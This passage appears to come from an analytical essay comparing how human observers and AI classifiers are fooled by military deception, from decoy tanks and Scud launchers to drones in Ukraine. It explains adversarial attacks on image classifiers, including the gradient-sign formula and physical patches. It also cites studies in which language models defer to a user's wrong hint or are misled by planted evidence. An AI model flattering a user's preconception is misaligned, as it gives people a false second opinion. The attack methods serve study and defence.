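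These results are fairly reassuring, but the Dutch analysts' careers did not depend on an earlier answer, as Zeira's did, and no enemy was choosing their evidence to fit what they already believed. The experiments therefore suggest that trained people can weigh evidence fairly, but they don't show how well a staff does when it has defended one view for months and receives reports designed to support it.

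### Do the remedies work?

Heuer's remedy was the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which several intelligence organisations teach. An analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, allowing for its credibility. The analyst then chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop analysts from just collecting support for the hypothesis they already favour.

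In a trial by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), half of 50 intelligence analysts were trained in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and half were not. All then worked on a problem with four hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, for which the researchers knew the correct probabilities. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The trained analysts skipped some steps, and most did not follow the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Without being asked, 80 percent of the untrained analysts drew up a table like the one used in ACH, so the two groups' methods differed less than the researchers had intended.

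Only about half a dozen experiments have tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) as a whole, and together they show little or no gain in accuracy. The layout of Heuer's ACH table, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, may also be wrong. Dhami and colleagues gave 161 university staff and students the same information in different formats, and people showed less bias when the hypotheses ran down the side and the evidence across the top.

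ACH is also vulnerable to deception. Radio traffic from Patton's fictitious army group suggested that the main landing would not be in Normandy, so an analyst who took it at face value would have counted it against the correct hypothesis. Analysts using the method are supposed to weigh the credibility of evidence, but if they could do that reliably, the deception would not have worked in the first place.

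Other remedies have done better in tests. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, corrected analysts' answers statistically instead of changing how they thought. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them logically consistent, so that, for example, the probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses covering every possibility added up to 100 percent, and then averaged across analysts. The average error fell by 61 percent. But averaging works best when people make different errors, and a deceiver tries to get everyone to make the same one.

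Commanders may also be more likely to believe a false picture when everyone in their headquarters has already accepted their theory. *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) found much less bias when people worked alone or in groups with mixed viewpoints.

### What does a classifier expect?

A classifier's training pictures give it expectations of a kind, including how common each label is. If 90 percent of the vehicles in those pictures were real tanks and 10 percent were decoys, a new picture that fits both equally well will tend to get a score of about 90 percent for "tank". But if the enemy has put out so many decoys that they make up half the objects in the field, the correct score for that picture is 50 percent.

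This resembles Magruder's principle, since the enemy benefits from what the observer already takes to be normal. But it is much easier to correct, because an engineer who knows the new proportions can divide the classifier's odds by nine, turning 9 to 1 into 1 to 1, without retraining it. The proportions are hard to find out, however, because armies don't disclose how many decoys they use.

The other three mechanisms carry over only in part:

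| Mechanism | In a commander or staff | In a classifier with fixed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Preconception | Belief about the enemy's plan, often with a stake in it | Patterns and proportions in the training data |
| Conditioning | Repetition dulls a warning sign | No effect from one picture to the next |
| False alerts | Staff demand more evidence next time | No effect, unless people change the threshold or stop listening |
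| Few cases | A rule drawn from a few past operations | Possible, if the training data has few examples of a target or setting |

A classifier with fixed settings would give the same reading to the same interference on the thirtieth day as on the first. But some detectors keep updating the background level they treat as normal, and slowly growing interference could mislead them much as it misled the British radar operators. Even when the settings are fixed, an enemy can condition the operators through the machine. If decoys set off a detector 50 times a day, its operators may raise the threshold or start ignoring the alerts.

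The largest difference between commanders and classifiers is that commanders have motives. They may believe a false picture because they hope for a quiet front, or because they dismissed the last alarm and want to protect their reputation. They can also invent a story in which a landing in Normandy is really a feint, which an ordinary image classifier cannot do. The "humans also err" argument therefore has some merit here, because human judgement adds weaknesses that the classifier lacks. But the same ability to ask what the enemy is trying to do can also make a person suspicious of a picture that looks too convenient.

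### Language models and a wrong hint

Large language models, which generate and interpret text, do work closer to an analyst's, and Maven's users already use some of them to help interpret an adversary's intent. The models can work from a hypothesis, look for evidence and produce an argument for a conclusion, so researchers have begun giving them the tests that psychologists give people.

Jhaveri and colleagues ran Wason's task on eleven models, counting versions of the same model with and without written-out reasoning separately. Each had 45 turns to find a hidden rule about three numbers. The models often proposed triples that fitted their own guess at the rule, and those that did this more often tended to find fewer rules. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) reports the same link in a different set of rule-discovery games.

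Two prompts borrowed from human experiments helped some of the models. The first was to try a triple that was the opposite of the last in some respect, and the second was to look for two complementary rules instead of one. For the six versions that reasoned in writing first, the two prompts raised average success from 42 to 56 percent. The other five averaged about 19 percent without the prompts, 25 percent with the first and 13 percent with the second. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 73 percent of the rules with neither prompt and 78 percent with either one. All these models are now old, so the failure rates matter less than the finding that the same advice can help one model and hurt another.

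A more recent experiment is closer to intelligence work. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of documents about fictional people and events, and had models search them to answer a question. In one version, the user added a wrong suggestion, said they were unsure, and asked the model to check. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 percentage points in six of the nine models with usable results. They detected no effect in the other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

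The six models went wrong at different stages. Two versions of GPT-5.6 found less of the evidence against the user's suggestion. Qwen3-Next usually found it but opened it less often. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 mostly opened it and still gave more wrong answers. An instruction to search for contrary evidence raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points. With the same instruction, MiniMax opened more of that evidence but became 10.5 points less accurate, so getting an observer to look at contrary evidence evidently does not guarantee a better judgement.

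Xiao and Yu also tested whether models stick with a failing line of search. Eight of nine models changed course less often after ten steps towards a dead end than after ten irrelevant steps. Qwen3-Next switched in 23.5 percent of cases after the dead-end steps, compared with 87 percent after the irrelevant ones. Describing the earlier work as the model's own rather than somebody else's made no detectable difference. Psychologists have linked the human version of this error to personal responsibility for the losing course, but the models' persistence apparently doesn't depend on it.

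It is less clear whether a wrong hint produces true confirmation bias. Xiao and Yu accept that a model may only be trusting or flattering the user. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) avoids the question of belief by defining confirmation bias in models as a tendency to amplify what the user's prompt presupposes. The cause may not matter much to a headquarters, since the commander's preconception affects the answer either way.

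Planted evidence is a separate problem. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) describes deceptive material made of statements that each look plausible but together support a false conclusion. Ordinary fact-checking does not stop it, because there may be no single statement to refute. The proposed defence is a second model that infers what the evidence seems intended to make the reader believe and attaches a warning. Allied deception planners built their stories in much the same way, mixing real divisions and bombing raids with false ones.

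Structured techniques have not reliably helped machines either. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, asked 15 models to propose explanations in 988 cases drawn from science, finance and accident investigation, among other fields. They then let the models use 12 analytic techniques, including ACH. The effect ranged from a gain of 88 rating points to a loss of almost 60, on a scale where about 365 points separated the best model from the worst. The techniques sometimes did harm by leading a model to discard possibilities too early. This was not a clean test of ACH, because the models could choose among the techniques and the ratings came mainly from another model's judgement of how good the explanations were, not from whether they proved true. Still, the results are about as mixed as those for human analysts.

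If an officer who expects an attack in the north asks a model to check, some models will search mainly for signs of one there, and their answer will look like a second opinion. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give such assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. A deceiver who has reinforced the officer's expectation may not need to fool the model separately.

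## How well do soldiers, pilots and analysts tell decoys from real targets?

Tank gunners, pilots and drone operators, unlike Zeira and the German generals of 1944, mainly have to decide whether an object is a real target. Classifiers do the same task, so evidence about these observers offers the fairest comparison with tests of machines. That evidence is patchy because the US Army kept the percentages from its best trial secret, and most wartime figures come from people with a stake in them.

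### Trials with American crews

In the spring of 1993, the US Army tested dummy M1 tanks and M2 infantry fighting vehicles at Fort Hunter Liggett in California. The dummies imitated the vehicles' appearance and heat. BRTRC's *Deception Algorithm* (1994), a contractor's study of how to use the results in war games, describes two tests.

In one test, observers looked at a group of dummies from various distances through the Army's standard visual and infrared sights, by day and by night. The testers collected 50 to 100 valid answers for each combination of range, sight type and light level. The chances of detecting a target and of identifying it correctly both fell steadily with distance.

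In the other test, a platoon of M1 tanks defended a position against a larger attacking force, sometimes with dummies and sometimes without. A large fraction of the recorded engagements were against dummies or other false targets, regardless of how well the crews could tell dummies from real tanks. The exact rates are in a classified annex, so the public record doesn't show how many crews mistook dummies for tanks.

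Those are different questions, because a crew can shoot at something without believing that it is a tank. BRTRC's formula for war games allows for this. Once a crew has detected a dummy, the chance that it fires is

$$P(\text{fire}) = P(\text{“tank”})\,P(\text{fire}\mid\text{“tank”}) + P(\text{“dummy”})\,P(\text{fire}\mid\text{“dummy”}) + P(\text{“unsure”})\,P(\text{fire}\mid\text{“unsure”})$$

where the words in quotation marks are the crew's own verdict. Suppose a crew sees 100 dummies and calls 40 of them tanks and 30 of them dummies, and is unsure about the other 30. It fires at 80 percent of the "tanks", 10 percent of the "dummies" and half of the doubtful ones. That makes 32 + 3 + 15 = 50 dummies attacked, although the crew took only 40 for tanks. Eighteen of the 50 attacks were on objects that it had not identified as tanks at all.

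In the real data, tank crews' firing rates did differ significantly depending on whether they had identified an object correctly. But BRTRC had only 2 to 60 samples for each combination of conditions, and it discarded the results for fighting vehicles because there were too few. BRTRC also could not tell from the data how much longer crews took to choose a target when dummies were present.

Dummies can help a defender even if they fool only some of the attackers. In combat models, they raised the number of attacking vehicles lost per defending vehicle lost by 20 to 50 percent. Attackers who fire at dummies have fewer rounds left for real tanks, and those who drive towards a dummy may expose the thinner armour on the sides and rear of their vehicles.

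Blanks (1994), in *An Effectiveness Analysis of the Tactical Employment of Decoys*, describes dummies deceiving an attacking battalion in an exercise at Hohenfels, Germany, in the late 1980s. Blanks commanded a tank company defending against a much stronger force, and he placed seven dummies in front of a northern approach that he could not cover properly. Around midnight, most of the attacking battalion came that way. It fired at the dummies and manoeuvred against them, which gave the real tanks clear shots at its flank, and it lost almost all of its leading armoured team. The account is Blanks's own, and he wanted the Army to use more decoys. The attack also took place at night, on an approach where the attackers had good reason to expect tanks.

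Distance and darkness do not always explain the mistake. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, relays an account of a 1987 NATO exercise in which the same type of decoy misled a helicopter pilot at 200 metres. The pilot should have had a good view at that range, but the account is second-hand and concerns only one person.

The broadest American trial, which US forces completed in 1995, tested aircrews in desert, temperate and subarctic settings. Many types of US attack aircraft flew controlled attacks on military targets before and after troops on the ground had used camouflage, decoys or both. These measures "greatly reduced" attacks on the correct target, particularly when they included decoys, and made aircrews aim less accurately, according to the summary in the US Army's Field Manual 20-3, *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (1999).

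The trial is good evidence that an enemy can make aircrews attack the wrong things. The manual gives no percentages, though, and even a percentage of "attacks on the correct target" would not separate crews who believed in a decoy from crews who could not see the target. Robitaille also cites a claim by China's army that decoys can raise the survival of forces and equipment by up to 40 percent, but that figure has the same problem and comes from an army with an interest in the result.

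All these trials tested decoys against people, though often they were looking through an infrared sight. None of the trials tested a classifier on the same view.

### The hunt for Scud launchers in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from large trucks that drove away after each launch. Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of these mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The total was already suspicious because US planners had estimated at the start of the war that Iraq had 36, although a Pentagon study later judged that estimate too low.

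The official Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), quoted in Frontline's *Weapons*, could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. United Nations inspectors found no hard evidence of it either, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

The aircrews had usually hit something, but the Survey concluded that most, and perhaps all, of the objects were decoys, vehicles such as tanker trucks, or other things that resembled a launcher on the sensors. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* repeats that conclusion, though it credits all 100 claims to aircraft. Neither account gives the number of claims that involved decoys. Crews that bombed ordinary trucks misidentified them without any Iraqi deception, so Iraq could have deceived anywhere from a handful of crews to nearly 100.

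The Survey also described the infrared and radar signatures of some of these trucks as impossible to distinguish from those of launchers. If that is literally true, d′ was zero for anyone who had only those signatures, and neither a more careful pilot nor a perfect classifier would have done better. Such errors reflect the sensor's limits and should not count for or against the person looking at the screen.

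Aircrews saw a Scud launch on 42 occasions, but on only eight of them could they find the target well enough to drop a weapon. More than 80 percent of launches took place at night, when crews could see the flame from a great distance but not the truck. The launcher could be five miles away in ten minutes, which left a circle of about 78 square miles to search (π × 5²). After 20 minutes at the same speed, the circle would be four times as large. On the other 34 occasions, crews failed because they had too little time and their sensors had too little resolution to find the real launcher, not because a decoy fooled them.

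A longer or sharper look at the same object could show whether a pilot accepted a dummy because his first view was poor or because the dummy was convincing. If the view was the problem, he should now reject the dummy. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* proposes building such a second look into the system. Software would filter out most false targets over a wide area, and aircrews and controllers would then get a high-resolution image of the few that remained, so a decoy would have to get past both the software and the people.

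Pressure to find launchers probably made crews more likely to attack false targets. Washington feared that the Scud attacks would draw Israel into the war, and the coalition planned about 4,750 sorties against the Scuds, according to Kipphut (2003), in *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts*. A crew under that much pressure has good reason to accept weaker evidence and attack anything that could plausibly be a launcher.

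Political pressure can lead forces to bomb the wrong targets even when nobody is deceived. In July 1944, Allied intelligence confirmed that Germany's fixed launch sites for V-1 and V-2 missiles were out of action, but Kipphut recounts that heavy bombers kept attacking them because of pressure from the British government. An attack on a worthless target is therefore weak evidence that the attacker believed it was valuable.

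### Kosovo and the missing tanks

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo. The Serbs set up dummy tanks, guns and bridges. For much of the campaign, NATO kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, so pilots often had to identify vehicles from small shapes on a display.

The count of destroyed equipment shrank after the war:

| | NATO, June 1999 | NATO, September 1999 | Newsweek, May 2000 |
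|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | about 450 | 389 | 20 |

NATO produced the September figures after a team compared the pilots' claims with cockpit video, satellite pictures and wrecks. Newsweek took its much lower figures from what it called a suppressed Air Force report, and said investigators had found evidence for only 58 of 744 strikes. US officers replied that the low figures covered only wrecks found on the ground, and that the Serbs had removed many damaged vehicles.

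The gap between 120 tanks and 14 doesn't measure how well the decoys worked, though people sometimes cite it that way. A pilot could also have claimed a tank without leaving a new wreck by missing, by hitting a tank that was already wrecked, or by damaging one that then drove away. So even if Newsweek was right, we can't count the other 106 tanks as successful decoys. The dispute shows that pilots and the analysts who checked their videos could be badly wrong about what the pilots had destroyed, but judging that is a slightly different skill from telling a decoy from a tank.

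Some of the Serbian decoys were also poor. Robitaille mentions inflatable bridges placed where there were no roads. A pilot who saw one for a few seconds might still have bombed it, but an analyst with a map could have rejected it however realistic it looked.

### Looking through more than one channel

R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for Britain's Air Ministry during the Second World War, argued that a fake is much easier to detect when the observer examines it through several independent channels at once. One such channel is a map, which can show that no road leads to a fake bridge, however realistic the bridge looks.

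British decoy fires worked against German bomber crews who relied largely on sight. After the German raid on Coventry in November 1940, Britain prepared sites in open country, known as Starfish, where large fires could be lit once a raid had begun. A specialist German unit used radio beams to find the target city and dropped incendiary bombs on it, and many later crews aimed at the flames. Those crews had only the few minutes of a bombing run to recognise a burning city at night from thousands of metres up, so a fire of about the right size in about the right place could look convincing.

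Britain eventually had more than 200 of these sites. The evidence that they worked is mostly the bombs that fell around them, but many bombs landed in fields anyway, so those bombs don't show how many crews were deceived. A crew with a reliable radio fix could have noticed that the fire was several miles from where the city should be. But Jones had helped to uncover the beams earlier in 1940, and British jamming made radio fixes less reliable.

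Signal detection theory gives Jones's point a rough size. If several channels are independent, and the observer gives each the weight it deserves, their d′ values combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$d'_{\text{combined}}=\sqrt{d_1'^2+d_2'^2+\dots+d_n'^2}$$

Suppose a dummy tank is good enough that an observer judging by eye has a d′ of 1. With his criterion halfway between tanks and dummies, he judges 69 percent of the tanks and 31 percent of the dummies to be real. If he has four independent channels with a d′ of 1 each, the combined d′ is 2, and the shares become 84 and 16 percent. If the dummy's builder forgot about heat, so that the infrared channel has a d′ of 3 while the others stay at 1, the combined d′ rises to about 3.5. The observer then accepts 96 percent of the tanks and only 4 percent of the dummies, even though the dummy is no worse on the other three channels.

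For a dummy tank, four useful channels are the following:

| Channel | What a real tank shows | What the dummy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Eye or ordinary camera | Shape, texture and shadow | A full-size shell, well painted |
| Infrared | A hot engine that later cools | Heaters that change at the right times |
| Radar | Strong reflections from metal | Reflectors or a metallic covering |
| Time | Movement, fresh tracks, crew, fuel trucks | People to move it and fake the traffic |

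The changes a real target shows over time are probably the hardest thing for a decoy to imitate. The US field manual lists vehicle tracks, disturbed earth and debris among the most common signs of military activity, so a tank that sits for three days in untouched grass should look odd. A tank that has driven all morning but shows no engine heat should also look odd. Robitaille notes that decoys often don't produce heat that is consistent or changeable enough to fool advanced thermal sensors.

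Because soldiers may find it very difficult to copy every signature of a large, complex target, the manual advises them to concentrate on the part of the spectrum in which the real target is most vulnerable. That is sensible against an enemy with only one good sensor, but an enemy with several could use another to expose the decoy. Decoy makers offer products that imitate more than one signature. The company Inflatech, for example, sells an inflatable rocket launcher with built-in heat sources and fabrics meant to match the radar reflection of the real one. A buyer would still want to know how many trained observers it fooled, which a matching signature doesn't show.

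More sensors do not necessarily provide more independent evidence. A colour photograph of a plywood tank adds little to a black-and-white one, because a realistic shell fools both. At Fort Hunter Liggett, the attackers had visual and infrared sights but still fired at the dummies, because the designers had prepared them for both. The observer also needs time to compare what the sensors show. An imagery analyst may be able to check yesterday's pictures of the same field, but a gunner who waits for more evidence may be killed before getting it.

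A deceiver who controls several channels can even turn Jones's advice against the victim, because a story that two channels confirm is more convincing than one that nobody could check. NATO doctrine, as quoted in *The Future of Deception in War*, requires that the enemy's own intelligence sensors be able to verify a deception in the time available, so planners expect the enemy to check and prepare evidence for him to find.

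Looking again can also be dangerous. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes making a false radio call near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, in January 2025. Knowing the Russians were listening, he pretended to be calling for help from a trench that his side might no longer hold. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker there with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, and searching the trench. The Russians had gone to check what they heard, as Jones would have recommended, and so revealed that they held the trench.

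### Decoys in Ukraine

Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2 December 2026) relays an account from Ukraine's 42nd Brigade, which filmed a dummy of a mobile launcher called the Kozerog. According to the brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, Russian troops put such dummies in plain view near a real weapon that they have hidden much better. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the source and may find the dummy first.

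Falin also described a damaged tank that the Russians had disguised as the one that had just been firing. The working tank was in a better-camouflaged shelter nearby.

These decoys had to fool a person, and they exploit when people stop searching. An operator told to find a launcher has an obvious reason to stop after finding one. A classifier that labels every object in every frame would not stop there, but it might well label the dummy a launcher and miss the hidden weapon.

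An operator who knows that dummies are left in view more often than real launchers can treat visibility as a sign that a launcher is a dummy. Suppose there are as many dummies as real launchers, and the Russians leave 80 percent of the dummies in view but only 20 percent of the real ones. Four out of five visible launchers will then be dummies, even if the dummies look exactly like real launchers. The US field manual advises soldiers to make a decoy slightly more conspicuous than the real target, which attracts the enemy but also gives an experienced enemy a clue.

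The brigade's account is a claim by one side in a war, and it gives no success rate. The brigade can film only the dummies it has recognised, so its account leaves out the ones that fooled it, which it may have recorded as destroyed launchers. This is the opposite of the gap in Whaley's data.

There is even less evidence about mannequins. Miller (2026), in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported on 9 November that Russia was placing them in trenches. The article warns that AI systems could mistake one for a soldier and waste ammunition on it, but doesn't report that any has. (It calls the systems Russian, presumably by mistake, since the mannequins are there to fool Ukrainian drones.) A mannequin has to fool the operator if a person guides the drone, and both the software and the operator if software picks out the figure and the operator approves the attack. Anyone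 with a thermal camera and a few minutes to watch should easily be able to reject a figure that never moves and shows no body heat.

Russia uses unarmed drones in much larger numbers. Since 2024, it has mixed foam Gerbera drones and wooden Parodiya drones with the armed Shaheds it sends against Ukrainian cities. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly, so a cheap drone produces a signal like an armed one's. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms, while the Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat has put the share at about 40 percent. The decoys have to get past a radar and its signal-processing software, then past the crew who decide whether to fire.

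That crew may fire at a decoy without being fooled. Suppose half of the incoming drones are unarmed and the radar cannot tell which. If an interceptor costs $500,000 and always hits, shooting at every drone costs $1 million for each armed one destroyed, which is worth paying if an armed drone would do more than $1 million in damage. With the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor that costs $2,500, the figure falls to $5,000. The defenders can know exactly how many decoys to expect and still be right to shoot at all of them. In Daniel and colleagues' terms, this is deception by ambiguity, and its victims need not hold any false belief. A count of decoys shot down would therefore greatly overstate how often people had mistaken a decoy for an armed drone, just as the count of dummies attacked overstated mistakes in the tank example.

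It is less clear how well such decoys work on an automated classifier. Maurin, who founded a company that develops decoys, thinks a false signature may fool a classifier at first, but that one later trained on confirmed examples will recognise it. He adds that even a decoy the system rejects might use up some of its capacity. He calls these ideas hypotheses, in contrast to his account of the trench at Pokrovsk, where he watched people react.

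## What fools a machine classifier?

A foam Gerbera drone and an armed Shahed can give the same radar echo. The radar's software has only the echo to work with, so it can't tell them apart, and neither could a person with the same data. But classifiers also make mistakes that don't require a convincing decoy. They can mislabel an input that is out of distribution, meaning unlike their training data. An enemy can also compute an adversarial example, an input altered to make the classifier mislabel it, often by a change that people barely notice.

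Researchers have written thousands of papers about adversarial examples, but these have so far been harder to use on the battlefield than a decoy or an unfamiliar disguise.

### Decoys and missing labels

Most classifiers have to pick from a fixed list of labels. If the list contains "tank" and "truck" but nothing for a plywood tank, the classifier can get a decoy right only by treating it as background. Its designers can add a "decoy" label, but then they need pictures of the enemy's decoys. A human gunner knows that decoys exist, even if he has never seen a particular one before.

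Large numbers of decoys can also do damage. In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagine a force that collects far more data than people can look at. Software searches all of it, and people check only what the software flags. Every decoy the software mistakes for a real target takes up the checkers' time. But the team tested only attempts to hide real targets and left decoys for later work, so its fairly reassuring conclusions don't cover dummy tanks.

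### A cardboard box and a fir tree

The standard story about out-of-distribution inputs comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official. He heard it from a manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and retells it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*. Engineers filmed Marines walking around and used the video to train a system to detect people. They then parked a robot running the system at an intersection and challenged the Marines to approach it from 300 metres away and touch it undetected.

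All of the Marines fooled the AI security camera. Two somersaulted the whole way, one hid under a cardboard box, and another stripped a fir tree and walked up covered in its branches. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Scharre's book describes eight Marines and six days of filming, and says two Marines, not one, were under the box, giggling.

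The Marines fooled the classifier without computing anything, by no longer looking like people walking, which was all the training video contained. Scharre says any human would have noticed a moving box. He is surely right about a box in daylight, but nobody seems to have run the same test on a sentry. The Marines had also appeared in the training video themselves, so they knew what was missing from it, an advantage an enemy would rarely have.

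The somersault story is second-hand and concerns one system, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not indicate what AI could do even in 2023. A detector trained on a much wider range of pictures should be harder to fool with a somersault. But the same problem has occurred in a real war. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the reporter Katrina Manson says that Maven's software worked poorly when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 because nobody had adapted it to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Engineers gathered new satellite pictures and retrained it, sometimes overnight.

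These were ordinary errors caused by snow rather than by Russian deception. An army could try to cause similar ones by covering its tanks with something that nobody has photographed before. Manson also reports that automatic target recognition on drones had not succeeded by early 2026. Maven's software, adapted for drones and trained on pictures of Chinese ships, could recognise a Chinese destroyer only some of the time. Late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone contributed to the problem, so this isn't evidence of deception either. It does mean that some military classifiers are only modestly accurate before any enemy tries to fool them.

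### Many small changes in the same direction

An adversarial example can look entirely normal to a person. It is easiest to see how with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it outputs "tank".

Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, which is about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Pixels with positive weights get darker and pixels with negative weights get brighter, so every change lowers the total. Each one lowers it by only 0.0002 on average, but together they come to

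$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2$$

A tank that scored +1 now scores −1, so the classifier no longer labels it a tank. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic formula, the probability of "tank" falls from 73 to 27 percent.

Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect, because most of the changes would cancel out. If every weight were 0.01 in size, random changes of plus or minus 0.02 would typically move the total by about 0.02 (0.01 × 0.02 × √10,000), a hundredth as much as changes that all push it the same way. A classifier can therefore handle grainy images and still be fooled by somebody who knows its weights.

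A neural network doesn't have one fixed weight per pixel, but calculus supplies a local substitute. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which it rises as each pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every pixel by the same small amount, e, in whichever direction raises the loss:

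$$x' = x + e\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\,\text{loss})$$

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1.

With e set at 0.25, this made one network mislabel 89.4 percent of handwritten digits, compared with about 1 percent of unaltered ones. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6 percent. People can easily see a change that large, but they can still read the digits. The researchers changed the label of a photograph, which has far more pixels, with an e of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

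### Why are networks open to this?

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the linear arithmetic mostly explained why classifiers can be fooled. Engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes the networks easier to train. As a result, small changes add up in a network much as they do in the example.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly. If it were true, the network should behave linearly between a picture and its altered version. The paper reports that it does not, and that it behaves less linearly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The formula still finds damaging changes, but near-linearity can't be the whole reason they work.

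Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a different explanation: pictures contain patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't use. They treat a feature as a function f that gives each picture a number, and write the label y as +1 or −1. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is also robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst small change δ to each picture:

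$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A gun barrel is probably a robust feature of a tank, because a faint change to the pixels will not remove it. A subtle texture might help identify a tank without being robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of feature, since both raise its accuracy.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs, ships and trucks. They altered each picture slightly until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, and then stored it under that label. To a person, the new collection looked entirely mislabelled. They trained fresh networks on it and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs:

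| Training pictures | Correct on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for every picture of a kind | 43.7% |
| Guessing | 10% |

The 43.7 percent result is more striking than the 63.3 percent one because, in that version, everything a person would recognise in a picture pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The network must therefore have learned something true from the faint alterations.

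This also helps explain transfer, the tendency of a pattern computed on one network to fool another that the attacker has never seen. Two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to pick up similar features. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that transferred patterns more often fooled the designs that learned more from the mislabelled pictures.

It is less certain how foreign these features are to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as natural features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

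In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) show that the features account is incomplete. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether pictures altered to fool the original also affected the copies. When the changes were very small, a sizable share of the successful attacks hardly affected the copies. These attacks exploited blind spots in one network rather than a general feature of the data.

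Small changes to an image usually undo attacks that rely on such blind spots. Crawford and colleagues took pictures altered by attacks designed not to transfer and applied the flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training. About 86 percent of the pictures returned to their correct label, whereas pictures altered by ordinary attacks kept their false label about 95 percent of the time. Images from an outdoor camera vary in similar ways, so an attacker who wants to fool a classifier with a painted object probably has to exploit general features.

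### From image files to painted objects

The attacks described so far require editing an image file. To edit an enemy's drone video, an attacker would first have to break into the enemy's network, where he could do more harm than getting a truck mislabeled. Without that access, he has to change the object itself.

The best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle from 2018, which Anish Athalye and colleagues covered in a pattern that made a classifier label it a rifle. They chose a pattern that worked on average over many simulated views, while older attacks had worked on a single fixed image. This showed that an adversarial example could work as a solid object. Other researchers attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and traffic-sign classifiers with stickers. The most portable version is the adversarial patch, a printed sheet that covers only part of the scene and is meant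 to work wherever it is placed.

In all these cases the camera could be close. A vehicle seen from a drone overhead is a harder setting, and *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) explains why. A printer can't reproduce every colour a computer can specify, a vehicle has only so much flat roof, and a distant camera blurs fine detail. In the paper's example, a patch is two metres wide and 256 cells across. If each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, it averages a block of about seven by seven cells. The patch is then about 36 pixels wide in the image, and detail smaller than a pixel is lost.

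### What an attacker must know and control

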